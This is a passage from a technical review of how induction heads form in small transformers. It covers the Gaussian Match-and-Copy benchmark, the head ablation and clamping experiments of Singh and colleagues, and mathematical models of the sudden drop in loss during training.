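Reddy's guessing stage depends on a fixed set of labels, which raises the question of whether the sudden rise does too. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, a benchmark from February 2026, has no labels at all. Each sequence consists of T random vectors e₁ to e_T, whose entries come independently from a normal distribution, and a query. The query is a noisy copy of one of them, e_t, at a position t chosen at random from 1 to T − 1. The network has to output a transformed version of the next vector:

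query = e_t / c² + noise

target = W e_(t+1) + noise

The matrix W stays the same throughout the task. The noise in the query is scaled so that the query has the same distribution as every other vector, so no vector stands out on its own. Only the correlation between the query and e_t reveals the match, and c controls the strength of that correlation. In the main example, T = 8, the vectors have 16 entries and c = 1.2. The dot product of the query with its match averages about 0.69, while its dot product with any other vector averages zero and typically deviates from that by 0.25. This makes the match much less clear than in Reddy's task.

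The researchers compute two main scores for every attention head. The previous-token score is the average attention from a position to the one before it, and the induction score is the attention from the query to the vector just after the match. As a check, they also run the network on a random sequence repeated twice and measure how much each token in the second half attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. They report the highest value of each score among all heads. When attention is spread evenly and T = 8, the previous-token score is about 34% and the induction score is 12.5%, so values near these do not indicate that a circuit has begun to form.

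In a two-layer network, both scores stayed near these starting values while the loss was flat, then rose to nearly 100% just as the loss dropped, and remained there. No head stood out at training step 120. By step 200, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token and heads in the second layer attended to the vector after the match. The same pattern appeared in networks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, in GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures, and in runs with up to 1,024 vectors per sequence. The rise was later and more gradual when correlations were weaker or when sequences were longer relative to the size of the vectors. The effect of length fits what Muşat and colleagues found in a simplified model, where the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the sequence length.

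So the sudden rise does not require a fixed set of labels. A network that cannot find the match can still use an easier strategy, averaging the seven possible answers, which lowers the squared error per entry from about 1.01 to about 0.87. Averaging also lets the network learn W because, as the paper points out, fitting the output while attention is still even recovers the correct W with enough data. Guessing helps Reddy's classifier in a similar way, although no run in the benchmark removes the help that averaging gives.

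The task's design also contributes to the regularity of the result. The researchers wanted a benchmark in which the circuit forms dependably and no shortcut works, and they succeeded. But their result is little evidence of how often the circuit forms in data that allow shortcuts, such as the fixed labels used by Reddy and by Singh and colleagues.

Networks without attention did much worse than the transformers, even with ten times as many training steps. The transformers' error came close to 0.01, the limit set by the noise. The best network without attention was S4, a state-space model that carries a compressed summary along the sequence, and its error levelled off at about 0.05. H3 and Hyena were built with similar recall tasks in mind, but neither got below 0.1. In 2022, Chan and colleagues had seen recurrent networks fail at few-shot classification, and this result suggests that the difficulty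 lies in retrieval itself.

### From random vectors to handwritten characters

The benchmark also tests whether the circuit works on other data. The researchers trained a small two-layer network on random vectors. They then froze its attention and feedforward layers, replaced its input and output layers, and trained only the new layers on Omniglot. They followed the standard Omniglot set-up from Singh et al. (2024) and tested the network only on characters it had not seen.

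The frozen network reached 99% accuracy, while an identical network trained from scratch did not reach it within the budget. The frozen network also reached 90% with at most a third of the computation the other network needed. The researchers chose the training settings to suit the network trained from scratch, so the comparison, if anything, understates the frozen network's advantage.

Once a new input layer has put the characters in a suitable form, the same attention heads can match and copy them, so the heads evidently do not rely on anything peculiar to random Gaussian vectors. But the query in this set-up exactly duplicates one of the exemplars, which means the new task is still to find a matching vector and copy what follows it. The transfer shows that the mechanism works on new kinds of input, but does not show whether it can handle a new relation between input and answer.

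The Omniglot test also lacks a control in which the frozen network is untrained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze untrained transformers and trained only their input and output layers. On a match-and-copy task with up to 30 pairs, two-layer networks with vectors of length 1,024 scored 100% and showed attention patterns like those of an induction circuit. With vectors of length 16, they scored 7.5%. The frozen network in the Omniglot test used vectors of length 128, between these two sizes, so an untrained network of that size might also learn part of the task.

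A frozen untrained network would probably do worse on Omniglot than on Zhong and Andreas's tasks. They could tune a separate vector for each token, and the same tokens appeared in testing. On Omniglot, a single input layer must handle characters it has never seen, so training has less freedom to fit the inputs to what the random heads do. Still, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* compares its frozen network only with one trained from scratch. Without a frozen untrained network for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 99% comes from the circuit learned on random vectors.

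Kim and colleagues found a limit to this kind of transfer. They trained networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves exactly, saved them as they left the plateau, and trained them further on regression and the product tasks. This did not noticeably shorten the plateaus on the new tasks, but networks saved from one function-learning task generally learned another faster. The function-learning tasks therefore share something helpful beyond an induction head, which Kim and colleagues could not identify. An induction head seems to speed up learning on other tasks that copying can solve, but to help little or not at all on tasks where the network must compute the answer.

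### What the timing can show about causes

When two measures rise together with accuracy, the curves don't show which change triggered the others. In Reddy's runs, either the previous-token head or the matching in the second layer may have caused the delay. The two could also have strengthened each other a little at every step, since improving either makes the other more useful. All of these would produce much the same curves. The query's attention to the correct label also measures nearly the same thing as accuracy, because a query that attends only to that label already has the answer. Its rise shows where the network gets the answer, but not why the network took so long to learn to do this.

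High head scores do not guarantee that the circuit works. In one-layer networks trained on *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the scores also rose, but the networks never solved the task. Each score is computed for a single head, so it does not measure whether a previous-token head in an earlier layer feeds the induction head.

A measure that rises before the jump does not necessarily reflect a cause of it. Both of Reddy's early measures rose well before the jump, so timing alone would not have distinguished them. The jump still happened when he blocked the extra attention to labels, but most runs failed when he made guessing useless.

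Attention sometimes improves before the loss does. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The share of attention on the numbers needed for each sum grew visibly while the loss was almost flat. To test whether this mattered, they multiplied the attention to those numbers by ten from the start of training, which shortened the plateau. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau.

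They also trained networks with some parts fixed in their final trained state. The plateau disappeared when attention was fixed this way, but remained when the feedforward layer was. Attention was therefore the bottleneck in that task, although Reddy's L = N runs suggest that an untrained classifier can be one too. Singh and colleagues had already separated the induction circuit's bottlenecks in 2024 by fixing one part of the computation at a time during training.

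## Interventions during training: three subcircuits inside the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward layers on sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, with K = 50 classes and L = 5 labels. Each layer had eight heads. A standard run covered about a million sequences, so each of the 78,400 training sequences appeared about 13 times on average. The run took seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, which made it practical to retrain the network many times with different parts altered.

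### The jump and the heads behind it

The loss first settled near log 2, with accuracy at about 50%. The network was giving roughly equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, much as Reddy's networks do before they learn to copy. Then the loss fell to nearly zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

The network succeeds on unseen characters, so matching works on new content. It also succeeds on held-back label pairs, so copying works for new combinations of labels. However, all five labels occurred in training, so neither test shows that the network could copy a label it had never seen.

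Singh and colleagues measured the "induction strength" of each second-layer head. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, this is the query's attention to position 2, the correct label, minus its attention to position 4, the wrong one. It ranges from −1 to 1. All eight heads gained some strength around the time of the jump, but Head 3 did so first and ended up strongest.

### Why removing one head at a time can mislead

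Researchers often test what a head does by ablating it in the trained network. When Singh and colleagues ablated the second-layer heads one at a time, removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and removing any other head hardly changed it. Taken at face value, these results suggest that none of the heads matters much.

The heads' contributions add up, however, so the others can make up for a missing one. Suppose that each of eight heads raises the score of the correct label by 2 relative to the other label in the sequence. Together they give it a lead of 16 and a probability of over 99.9999%. Removing one head still leaves a lead of 14, so accuracy stays the same even though each head contributes an eighth of the full lead. One head alone gives a lead of 2, or a probability of 88%.

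Singh and colleagues therefore also tried the reverse, switching off all the second-layer heads except one. Head 3 alone scored about 98%, with 1,553 errors on the 78,400 training sequences. Head 2 alone scored 75% and Head 5 about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels. Without Head 3, the other seven heads together also reached about 98%. When the researchers switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each addition.

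The same problem arose in the first layer, which had three previous-token heads (Heads 1, 2 and 5). Removing them one at a time suggested that only Head 2 was important. The researchers then kept a single head in each layer and tested every combination. To isolate the effect on matching, they stored the second layer's value vectors from a run of the intact network and reused them in the reduced network, so any loss of accuracy had to come from worse attention.

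The network still scored 90% with first-layer Head 2 and second-layer Head 3. First-layer Head 2 also supported second-layer Heads 1 and 2. First-layer Head 1 supported second-layer Head 3, and first-layer Head 5 supported second-layer Heads 1 and 3. The connections between previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second are therefore many-to-many.

The other five first-layer heads help with copying. When Singh and colleagues removed them while keeping the second layer's attention as it was in the intact network, accuracy fell to 34%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%. The copied information in this network therefore depends partly on the first layer, whereas in the simplest account of the circuit, the induction head copies the label directly from that label's own vector.

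### Training with fewer heads

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that ablating a finished model shows only what the model needs at that point in training. To find out what the model needs in order to learn, Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but the jump came later than in the full network. The additional heads aren't needed to solve the task, but they speed up learning.

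Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, which suggests that the head that reduces the loss fastest becomes the strongest. But this does not explain the order in which the other heads emerged, since Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was the third slowest when trained alone. Pairing Head 3 with any one other head brought the loss curve close to that of the full network.

Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence that the later heads form to correct the errors Head 3 still makes. Head 5 scored 56% on the sequences that Head 3 got wrong, below its usual 65%, so these sequences seem to be harder for both heads. But Head 3 copied two of the five labels less reliably than the rest, and Heads 1 and 5 made almost no errors on those two.

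The researchers found these copying errors by setting each head's attention entirely on the correct label. Head 7 still gave the right answer only 71% of the time, so a head can find the right label and fail to turn it into the right output. Most earlier work on induction heads focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

### How clamping works

To study how these abilities develop, Singh and colleagues introduced clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training. They took the idea from optogenetics, a neuroscience method for controlling neurons with light.

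Suppose the researchers want to know how quickly the network learns to copy if matching already works. From the start of training, they overwrite an induction head's attention on every sequence so that the query attends only to the label that follows its match. On A 0 B 1 A, the query puts an attention weight of 1 on position 2 and 0 on every other position. On B 0 A 1 A, it puts the 1 on position 4 instead. The output no longer depends on the parameters that would normally produce this attention, so training doesn't adjust them. The loss curve shows how fast the rest of the network learns.

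Singh and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler intervention, inserting a trained first layer and freezing its weights. They used first layers from three runs that had different starting weights. The second layer learned much faster when its own starting weights came from the same run as the first layer. All three first layers stored the previous token, but in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn which directions to read. Freezing weights therefore mixes the benefit of a working first layer with how well the two layers happen to fit, a problem that overwriting activations avoids.

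### Five computations

Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right directions in the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the key with the same content.
5. It copies the value to the output.

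Computation 3 serves two purposes. Reading the query and key is part of matching, while reading the value is part of copying.

The researchers used second-layer Head 3 for these experiments because it produces a jump even on its own. They clamped different combinations of computations and looked at the shape of the loss curve. If a plateau and jump remained, the parts still being learned probably depended on one another. If the loss fell smoothly from the start, they took the remaining part to be a single subcircuit.

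| Clamped | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 5 | Plateau, then a jump over about 200,000 sequences |
| Attention to the previous token | 2 to 5 | Similar plateau and jump |
| All of layer 1 | 3 to 5 | Much sharper jump, over about 75,000 sequences |
| Copying | 1, 2, 4 and the query and key part of 3 | Short plateau, then a jump over about 50,000 sequences |
| Layer 1 and copying | 4 and the query and key part of 3 | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
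| Layer 1 and matching | 5 and the value part of 3 | Smooth exponential fall |

The researchers clamped only the attention to the previous token by making a first-layer head put all its attention on that token. Doing this to one head or several made little difference. Doing it to all eight first-layer heads made learning much slower, presumably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

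Clamping the whole first layer took two passes through the network. In the first pass, for the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the second layer received A A 0 B A. Each of the three middle positions held the token before it, as it would after a perfect previous-token head. The first position kept its A because it has no earlier token, and the query also kept its A. The second layer computed its attention from this input. In the second pass, it received the original sequence and applied the same attention to it, so that it could copy the labels.

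To clamp copying, the researchers used the query's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence directly as those labels' output scores. The network then gave the right answer as soon as it attended more to the correct label than to the wrong one.

### From five computations to three subcircuits

With the first layer supplied, the jump became shorter but did not disappear, so the second layer must contain parts that depend on each other. Supplying matching as well removed the jump. What remained was copying, which the network learned smoothly. With the first layer and copying supplied, matching was also learned more or less smoothly. Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits mainly determine when the jump occurs:

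- The previous-token subcircuit attends to the previous token and stores its content (computations 1 and 2).
- The match subcircuit compares the query with the stored content (4 and the query and key part of 3).
- The copy subcircuit turns the selected label into the output (5 and the value part of 3).

None of the reported runs trained the previous-token subcircuit alone, with matching and copying both supplied. The evidence for including it in the list is that the jump became shorter when the researchers supplied it. That it is learned smoothly is inferred from how the other two subcircuits behave. The researchers judged smoothness from the shape of the curves, without a formal test, and described the matching curve only as "more exponential".

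Besides supplying two computations, the first-layer clamp makes the task a bit easier, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. In the ordinary network, a label's position holds its own content and the stored exemplar in one vector, and the second layer has to separate them. The clamp supplies them in separate passes. Supplying attention to the previous token changed little, so most of the improvement came from supplying the stored content, keeping it separate, or both, but the experiment doesn't show which.

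The researchers also tested how good matching has to be before copying becomes easy to learn. They fixed one second-layer head at a chosen induction strength and left the others free. At a strength of 0.4, for example, the fixed head put 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. The loss fell smoothly at full strength and more slowly at lower strengths. At zero, the usual plateau and jump returned.

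At a strength of −1, with all the attention on the wrong label, the loss again fell smoothly. The network copied both labels from the sequence and subtracted the wrong one. Such "anti-induction" heads sometimes arose without a clamp when there were only two labels in total. They worked less well on unseen label pairs when their attention was imperfect, which may explain why ordinary training with more labels does not produce them.

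Muşat and colleagues later arrived at a similar division in a different way. They simplified the two-layer transformer until 19 numbers described its entire training, and found that only three became large. These three control attention to the previous token, matching and the output. When they allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly sooner than before. Their simplified network stores what each layer retrieves separately by design, so the difficulty of separating two tokens in one vector doesn't arise. The result still supports the claim that copying has to be learned alongside the two parts researchers had already suspected.

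### More classes delay matching, more labels delay copying

Increasing either the number of classes or the number of labels delayed the jump. The full network's curve doesn't show why, so Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with all but one subcircuit supplied.

With more classes, the network took longer to learn matching but learned to copy as quickly as before. With more labels, it took much longer to learn to copy, and matching was unaffected. The researchers suggest that more classes require more precise matching, because the head has more characters to tell apart, while more labels require more precise copying.

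They also supplied only the first layer and let the network learn matching and copying together. Both changes to the data slowed learning in this case, so studying the induction head as a whole would have hidden how their effects differ. The main findings held across five sets of starting weights, although with some sets the full network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

Chan and colleagues found that more classes favoured in-context learning, but their labels were fixed, so adding classes also made memorising harder. Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so adding classes made only matching harder.

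The researchers suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is hard to infer from their task, which uses separate sets of tokens for exemplars and labels. In text, the same word can play either role, so a larger vocabulary would increase both the number of words to match and the number to copy at once.

### What clamping adds to observation

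Progress measures track a network through ordinary training, where each part develops under the influence of all the others. Singh and colleagues compared this method with intervening during training. They took saved versions of the network from an ordinary run, gave each one perfect attention to the correct label, and measured the loss to see how well the network could copy at that point. The resulting curve still contained a jump. When they supplied perfect attention during training as well, the loss fell smoothly.

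Both results are correct because they describe copying under different conditions. The progress measure shows how copying develops while matching is still poor, whereas clamping shows how it would develop if matching were perfect. Copying has no plateau when matching is clamped, which supports the view that the delay comes from the parts having to develop together. Singh and colleagues illustrate this view with a simple model of three interacting vectors.

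Each subcircuit also learns much faster alone than the full network does. The researchers hope that short clamped runs could therefore predict how changes to the data will affect a full run. So far these runs have predicted the direction of the effect, but the researchers have no formula for calculating the full network's delay from the subcircuits' delays.

Clamped training differs from ordinary training in ways that limit such predictions. The supplied parts are perfect from the first step, whereas in an ordinary network they start poor and improve gradually. The copying clamp also rules out every label that is not in the sequence, so the network starts by choosing between two labels instead of five and never has to learn to limit its guesses to the labels present. Clamping can show that a part would learn quickly under ideal conditions, but not how much each part contributes to the delay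 in an ordinary run.

The method also requires researchers to know the finished mechanism well enough to supply its parts. On A 0 B 1 A the right attention pattern is obvious, but in ordinary text many patterns might help predict the next word. Clamping requires the training data and the ability to retrain, while progress measures require only saved versions of the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped run takes about three times as much compute per step as a progress measure, though it may need far fewer steps.

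### Later interventions

Clamping has since helped to rule out two explanations of why copying appears and then fades. In *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, Singh (2025) used the two-layer network that first copies and later adopts the hybrid strategy. When he prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, copying never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed much as before, so the network doesn't need to learn copying first.

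Singh also tested whether copying appears only because some heads happen to start out close to the solution. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads in the ordinary run, and removing them from the trained network eliminated copying. When he retrained the network from the same starting weights with these heads switched off throughout, copying emerged only slightly later, so other heads must have taken over their role. A trained network may therefore depend on heads that it could have learned the task without.

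Interventions on other tasks suggest that attention is the main source of delay. Gopalani and Hu found that strengthening the correct attention shortened the plateau even when they started doing so 25, 50 or 75 steps into training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, raised the attention scores of the relevant positions in two synthetic tasks. In one, the network had to predict how a row of coloured cells would change under local rules. With 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the added attention it learned almost immediately. This is consistent with how smoothly the network learned copying once Singh and colleagues had supplied matching. However, Baherwani and colleagues caution that the right attention in their tasks depends on position, whereas an induction head has to find its match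 by content.

Baherwani and colleagues also examined Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each prompt, they found the first saved version of a model that answered correctly and inserted its attention patterns into the version saved just before. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads restored most of the missing ability, so the rest of the earlier model was evidently almost ready to use the new patterns. On a repetition task, these heads included previous-token and copying heads. But they selected the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, and they did not continue training after the replacement. The result shows what the earlier model lacked, but it does not explain why the model took so long to learn it.

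Other researchers have changed the weight of particular tokens in training instead of fixing activations. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight to tokens that form repeated patterns. This could make induction heads form sooner, but early in training it delayed or even prevented their formation. According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) also used reweighting to accelerate, delay or prevent induction heads in a language model with three million parameters. Such experiments leave the network free to develop its own mechanism, but they affect everything it learns from those tokens and can't isolate matching from copying. The dependence on timing is also a reason for caution about clamps that start at the first step, since the same clamp might have a different effect if it started later.

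It is unclear how far the division into three subcircuits extends beyond small networks. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a transformer with just one more layer, in which three different induction circuits compete during training. Clamping one circuit in such a network might simply favour it over the others.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three larger language models, each with about a billion parameters, and found that induction appeared early in all of them, but the heads responsible for it changed considerably afterwards. In OLMoE, the two heads most specialised for induction when it first appeared had lost nearly all of that specialisation by the end of training. Following a single head, as Singh and colleagues did with Head 3, would miss this change.

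## Mathematical models of why the rise is sudden

Experiments that train networks with some parts of the copying mechanism already supplied suggest that copying appears late in training because its parts have to develop together. Researchers have explored this idea with mathematical models that represent the whole network with a few numbers, so they can calculate the course of training instead of only observing it.

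### A product of three vectors

The simplest of these models, from Singh and colleagues, has no attention, no sequences and no labels. It extends a two-vector model by Jermyn and Shlegeris. Three vectors a, b and c start near zero and have to reproduce the products of three target vectors a*, b* and c*:

loss = ½ Σ (a*_i b*_j c*_k − a_i b_j c_k)²

The sum runs over every combination of entries. If b and c already have their final values, a is learned smoothly. If only c has its final value, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. The plateau is longer if all three vectors must be learned.

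The reason is easier to see when each vector is a single number with a target of 1. Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) · bc

With b = c = 1, a grows at a rate of 1 − a and approaches the target exponentially. But if all three numbers are 0.01, the rate is only about 0.0001, because it is multiplied by both b and c. For the same reason, b and c also grow slowly. Starting from 0.01, a number reaches 0.5 after 0.7 units of time if it is trained alone, 4 units if two numbers are trained together, and 98 units if all three are.

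The loss falls by less than a quarter in those 98 units, then drops to 7% of its starting value in the next 1.4 units.

A model that started at exactly zero would never learn, because all the slopes of the loss are zero there. Singh and colleagues prove that this point is a saddle, with the loss falling in some directions and rising in others. With two vectors, the curvature at zero is enough to show this. With three, the curvature is also zero, and a small step of size ε in the best direction lowers the loss only in proportion to ε³.

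The model shows that mutual dependence alone can produce a plateau and a jump. It doesn't show that an induction circuit has this kind of dependence, because the product is an illustration and isn't derived from attention.

### Reducing the circuit to three strengths

Reddy derived a model from the circuit itself, starting from his stripped-down network with a few trainable numbers in place of the attention layers. With only two of these numbers, one for attention to the previous token and one for matching, the network still responded to burstiness, the number of classes, variation within classes and class frequency much as the full network did. He then reduced the classifier to a single number too. This leaves three strengths:

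- s₁ sets how strongly a label attends to the exemplar before it.
- s₂ sets how strongly the query attends to a match.
- s₃ sets how well the output layer recognises each label's vector and tells it apart from the others.

Take a sequence of N pairs in which one exemplar matches the query. In the first layer, the label after that exemplar gives it a score of s₁ and gives every other token a score of zero. The number of other tokens ranges from 1 for the first label to 2N − 1 for the last, and Reddy uses the average, N. The exemplar therefore receives a share e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + N) of the label's attention, and the same share of its content ends up stored at the label. The query's score for the correct label is s₂ times this share:

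y = s₂ e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + N)

In the second layer, the query chooses among 2N + 1 positions. The correct label receives e^y / (e^y + 2N) of its attention, and each other position receives 1 / (e^y + 2N). The output layer gives each label a score that depends on how much attention it received. The correct label's lead over another label in the sequence is s₃ times the difference in their attention. Its lead over a label that isn't in the sequence is s₃ times all the attention on the correct label:

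z = s₃ (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = s₃ e^y / (e^y + 2N)

There are N − 1 wrong labels in the sequence and L − N outside it, so the cross-entropy loss is

loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

With N = 8 and L = 32, as in Reddy's main experiments, the formula gives these values:

| s₁ (previous token) | s₂ (match) | s₃ (output) | Attention on the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
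| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% | 3.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 6% | 2.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 6% | 2.73 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 13% | 1.43 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 99% | 3.47 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 99% | nearly 0 |

Increasing the output strength alone lowers the loss toward a limit of log 8, or 2.08, because it lets the network guess among the labels present. With no output strength, even nearly perfect attention leaves the loss at its starting value. Attention to the previous token does not lower the loss until the query uses the information it stores. Matching helps even when the first layer is untrained, because a label that attends evenly to everything before it still stores a little of its exemplar.

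### How the slope builds up

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so the slopes at the start determine what the network learns first. When all three strengths are zero, changing s₁ or s₂ makes no difference, because s₃ multiplies everything they do. The slope in s₃ is

−(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

which is −0.044 for N = 8 and L = 32. The output strength is therefore the only one that grows at first, and it grows slowly.

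As s₃ grows, it creates a slope for matching, with the slope in s₂ steepening from about −0.006 when s₃ is 1 to about −0.12 when s₃ is 20. By then the slope in s₃ has weakened to −0.03, so matching has become the quicker way to lower the loss. The slope in s₁ stays at zero until s₂ starts to grow. When Reddy simulated gradient descent on this formula, s₃ rose gradually through the slow stage, then s₂ and s₁ rose quickly and the loss dropped sharply, in what he calls a cliff. He attributes the steepness to nested exponentials, since s₁ acts through one in the formula for y, and y acts through another in the formula for the output.

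The same formula explains why networks learn to copy smoothly when researchers clamp matching. If the query attends only to the correct label from the start, the loss becomes log(1 + (L − 1)e^(−s₃)). This loss starts with a slope of −0.97, 22 times as steep as in ordinary training, and has no flat stretch.

### When guessing is no help

If L = N, the starting slope in s₃ vanishes too. For small strengths, the loss is then approximately

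log N − ((N − 1)/N) · s₂s₃ / ((N + 1)(2N + 1))

This resembles the two-vector product model. The loss falls only if s₂ and s₃ have the same sign, and neither can grow until the other has moved away from zero.

It also explains why some of Reddy's networks failed to learn copying when L = N. An induction head forms if both strengths become positive. If both become negative, the query attends less to the correct label, and the output layer counts attention to a label against that label. This also lowers the loss, but inefficiently, because with eight pairs, a query that gives the correct label no attention still spreads its attention over 16 other positions, and each wrong label receives only a sixteenth of it. In the simulations, small differences near zero determined whether the strengths became positive or negative. Even the successful runs took much longer than runs with L > N.

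### What the formula simplifies

Reddy notes that his formula ignores the randomness of training batches, the finite length of the vectors and the noise that the exemplars' own vectors add to the output. The formula also uses an average number of competing tokens, which introduces an error. When attention is spread evenly, the formula puts the share of a label's attention that goes to its exemplar at 11%, while the true average for eight pairs is 17%.

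The formula also gives only the correct label a matching score, a simplification that affects the role of the first layer more. The loss can therefore fall to nearly zero with s₁ = 0 if s₂ reaches 50 and s₃ is 20. In a real network, an untrained first layer spreads the matching exemplar over all later positions, so many of them partly match the query. Strong matching would then raise the scores of wrong positions too, so the previous-token head is probably more necessary than the formula implies.

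### Why 19 numbers can describe the whole network

Reddy chose which quantities to keep, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that training confines a simplified transformer to a few quantities. Their network has two single-head attention layers and a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends what it retrieves to the existing vector instead of adding it, and uses a single matrix in place of the usual query and key matrices. Exemplars and labels are vectors of length D, and the network is trained with squared error to reproduce the correct label's vector. Every exemplar also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with its two halves swapped, so the network must learn this swap to attend to the previous token.

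The network has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. All weights start at exactly zero.
2. Each training step uses the average gradient over all possible sequences.
3. The data are equally likely in every orientation, so rotating all exemplars and labels together leaves their distribution unchanged, as does rotating the position vectors in a way that respects the swap.

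When a block of weights compares the content of two tokens, rotating or reflecting the data also rotates or reflects the block's average gradient G. But the transformed data have the same distribution as the original data, so G must be unchanged by every rotation and reflection.

Very few matrices have this property. Reversing the sign of one coordinate flips the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that row and column, so those entries must be zero. Swapping two coordinates exchanges two diagonal entries, so they must be equal. The block is therefore one number times the identity matrix. For blocks that compare positions, the same reasoning leaves two numbers, one multiplying the identity and one multiplying the swap. Blocks that compare content with position must be zero.

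Weights that start at zero have this structure, and every update preserves it. Counting the blocks gives 3 numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output, whatever the length of the vectors or the sequence. Ordinary training on random batches produced matrices with the same structure plus some noise.

The three numbers that grow large correspond exactly to Reddy's, as Muşat and colleagues point out, and broadly to the subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping:

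| Strength | Reddy | Singh and colleagues | Muşat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Attention to the previous token | Previous-token subcircuit, including storage of the content | First-layer weight on the position swap |
| s₂ | Attention from the query to a matching buffer | Match subcircuit, including where to read the query and key | Second-layer weight on content that the first layer retrieved |
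| s₃ | Output layer's ability to tell labels apart | Copy subcircuit, including where to read the value | Output weight on content that the second layer retrieved |

The subcircuits include more because both reduced models have separate storage built in.

### The order in which the parts develop

To calculate how long each part takes, Muşat and colleagues let only the three strengths change. They also assume that all input vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, and that the query always matches the last exemplar. The network can't exploit this fixed place, because the position vectors are random and don't reveal which pair is last. In the proof, a position also cannot attend to itself. The loss then simplifies to

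loss = 1 − 2s₃p + s₃²q

where p is the attention on the correct label and q is the sum of the squares of all the attention weights:

p = e^y / (e^y + 2N − 1)

y = s₂ e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + 2N − 2)

The score y has the same form as Reddy's, but with 2N − 2 in place of N because the last label can attend to more tokens than the average label can.

Attention starts out even, so p and q both equal 1/(2N). The output strength then changes at the rate (1 − s₃)/N and reaches ½ after about 0.7N units of time. The network has learned to output the average of everything in the sequence, which lowers the loss only to 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.94 for N = 8.

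Matching grows at a rate of about s₃/(2N²). One factor of 1/N arises because a first layer that attends evenly stores only a small part of the exemplar at its label. The other arises because the query's attention is spread over many tokens, so a slightly better match changes the output very little. Once s₃ is close to 1, matching therefore takes about N² units of time to reach ½.

Attention to the previous token develops after matching because its strength, s₁, grows at roughly s₂ times the rate of s₂ itself. In long sequences, this makes s₁ approximately s₂²/2, so it is only about ⅛ when matching reaches ½. Muşat and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently long sequences, the output always develops first, then matching, then attention to the previous token. The output takes time proportional to N, and the other two take time proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes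 the induction head take about four times as long to appear.

In the theorem, a strength has "emerged" when it passes ½, well before the network can copy. With N = 8, when the last of the three strengths passes ½, the correct label gets only about 7% of the query's attention, compared with 6.25% at the start, and the loss is still on its plateau. In the experiment testing the theorem, the researchers lowered the threshold for s₁ and s₂ to 0.1 to make the difference between them easier to see.

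The quadratic growth should also apply to the jump. With s₃ near 1 and s₁ near s₂²/2, matching grows at about e^(s₂²/2)/(2N²) until the first layer's attention becomes sharp. This growth accelerates so strongly that, in long sequences, the jump occurs after roughly 2.5N² units of time.

The low threshold also explains why the fixed order is consistent with Reddy's measurements, in which both halves of the circuit appeared together. The strengths pass ½ one after another while attention is still nearly uniform. By the time either attention pattern is visible, each half is already speeding up the other's growth.

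### How the delay grows in an ordinary transformer

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured the delay in transformers with feedforward layers and a cross-entropy loss. Their task uses N pairs of tokens followed by a query, and the network has to output the partner of the matching token. With V different tokens in all, the number of training steps before accuracy reached 5% closely followed

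steps = 0.55 × V^0.79 × N^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the delay by about 4.8, compared with 4 in the theory of Muşat and colleagues. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by about 1.7. The two attention layers learned their patterns at the same time, and there was only one jump.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for N is high because the network must learn two attention patterns jointly, and each adds to the exponent. They base this on a simpler model with one attention pattern and an output matrix. In that model, attention gets no useful training signal until the output matrix has begun to learn, and the output matrix learns slowly while attention is spread evenly. The resulting plateau grows roughly in proportion to the length of the sequence, so two patterns would give an exponent of about 2.

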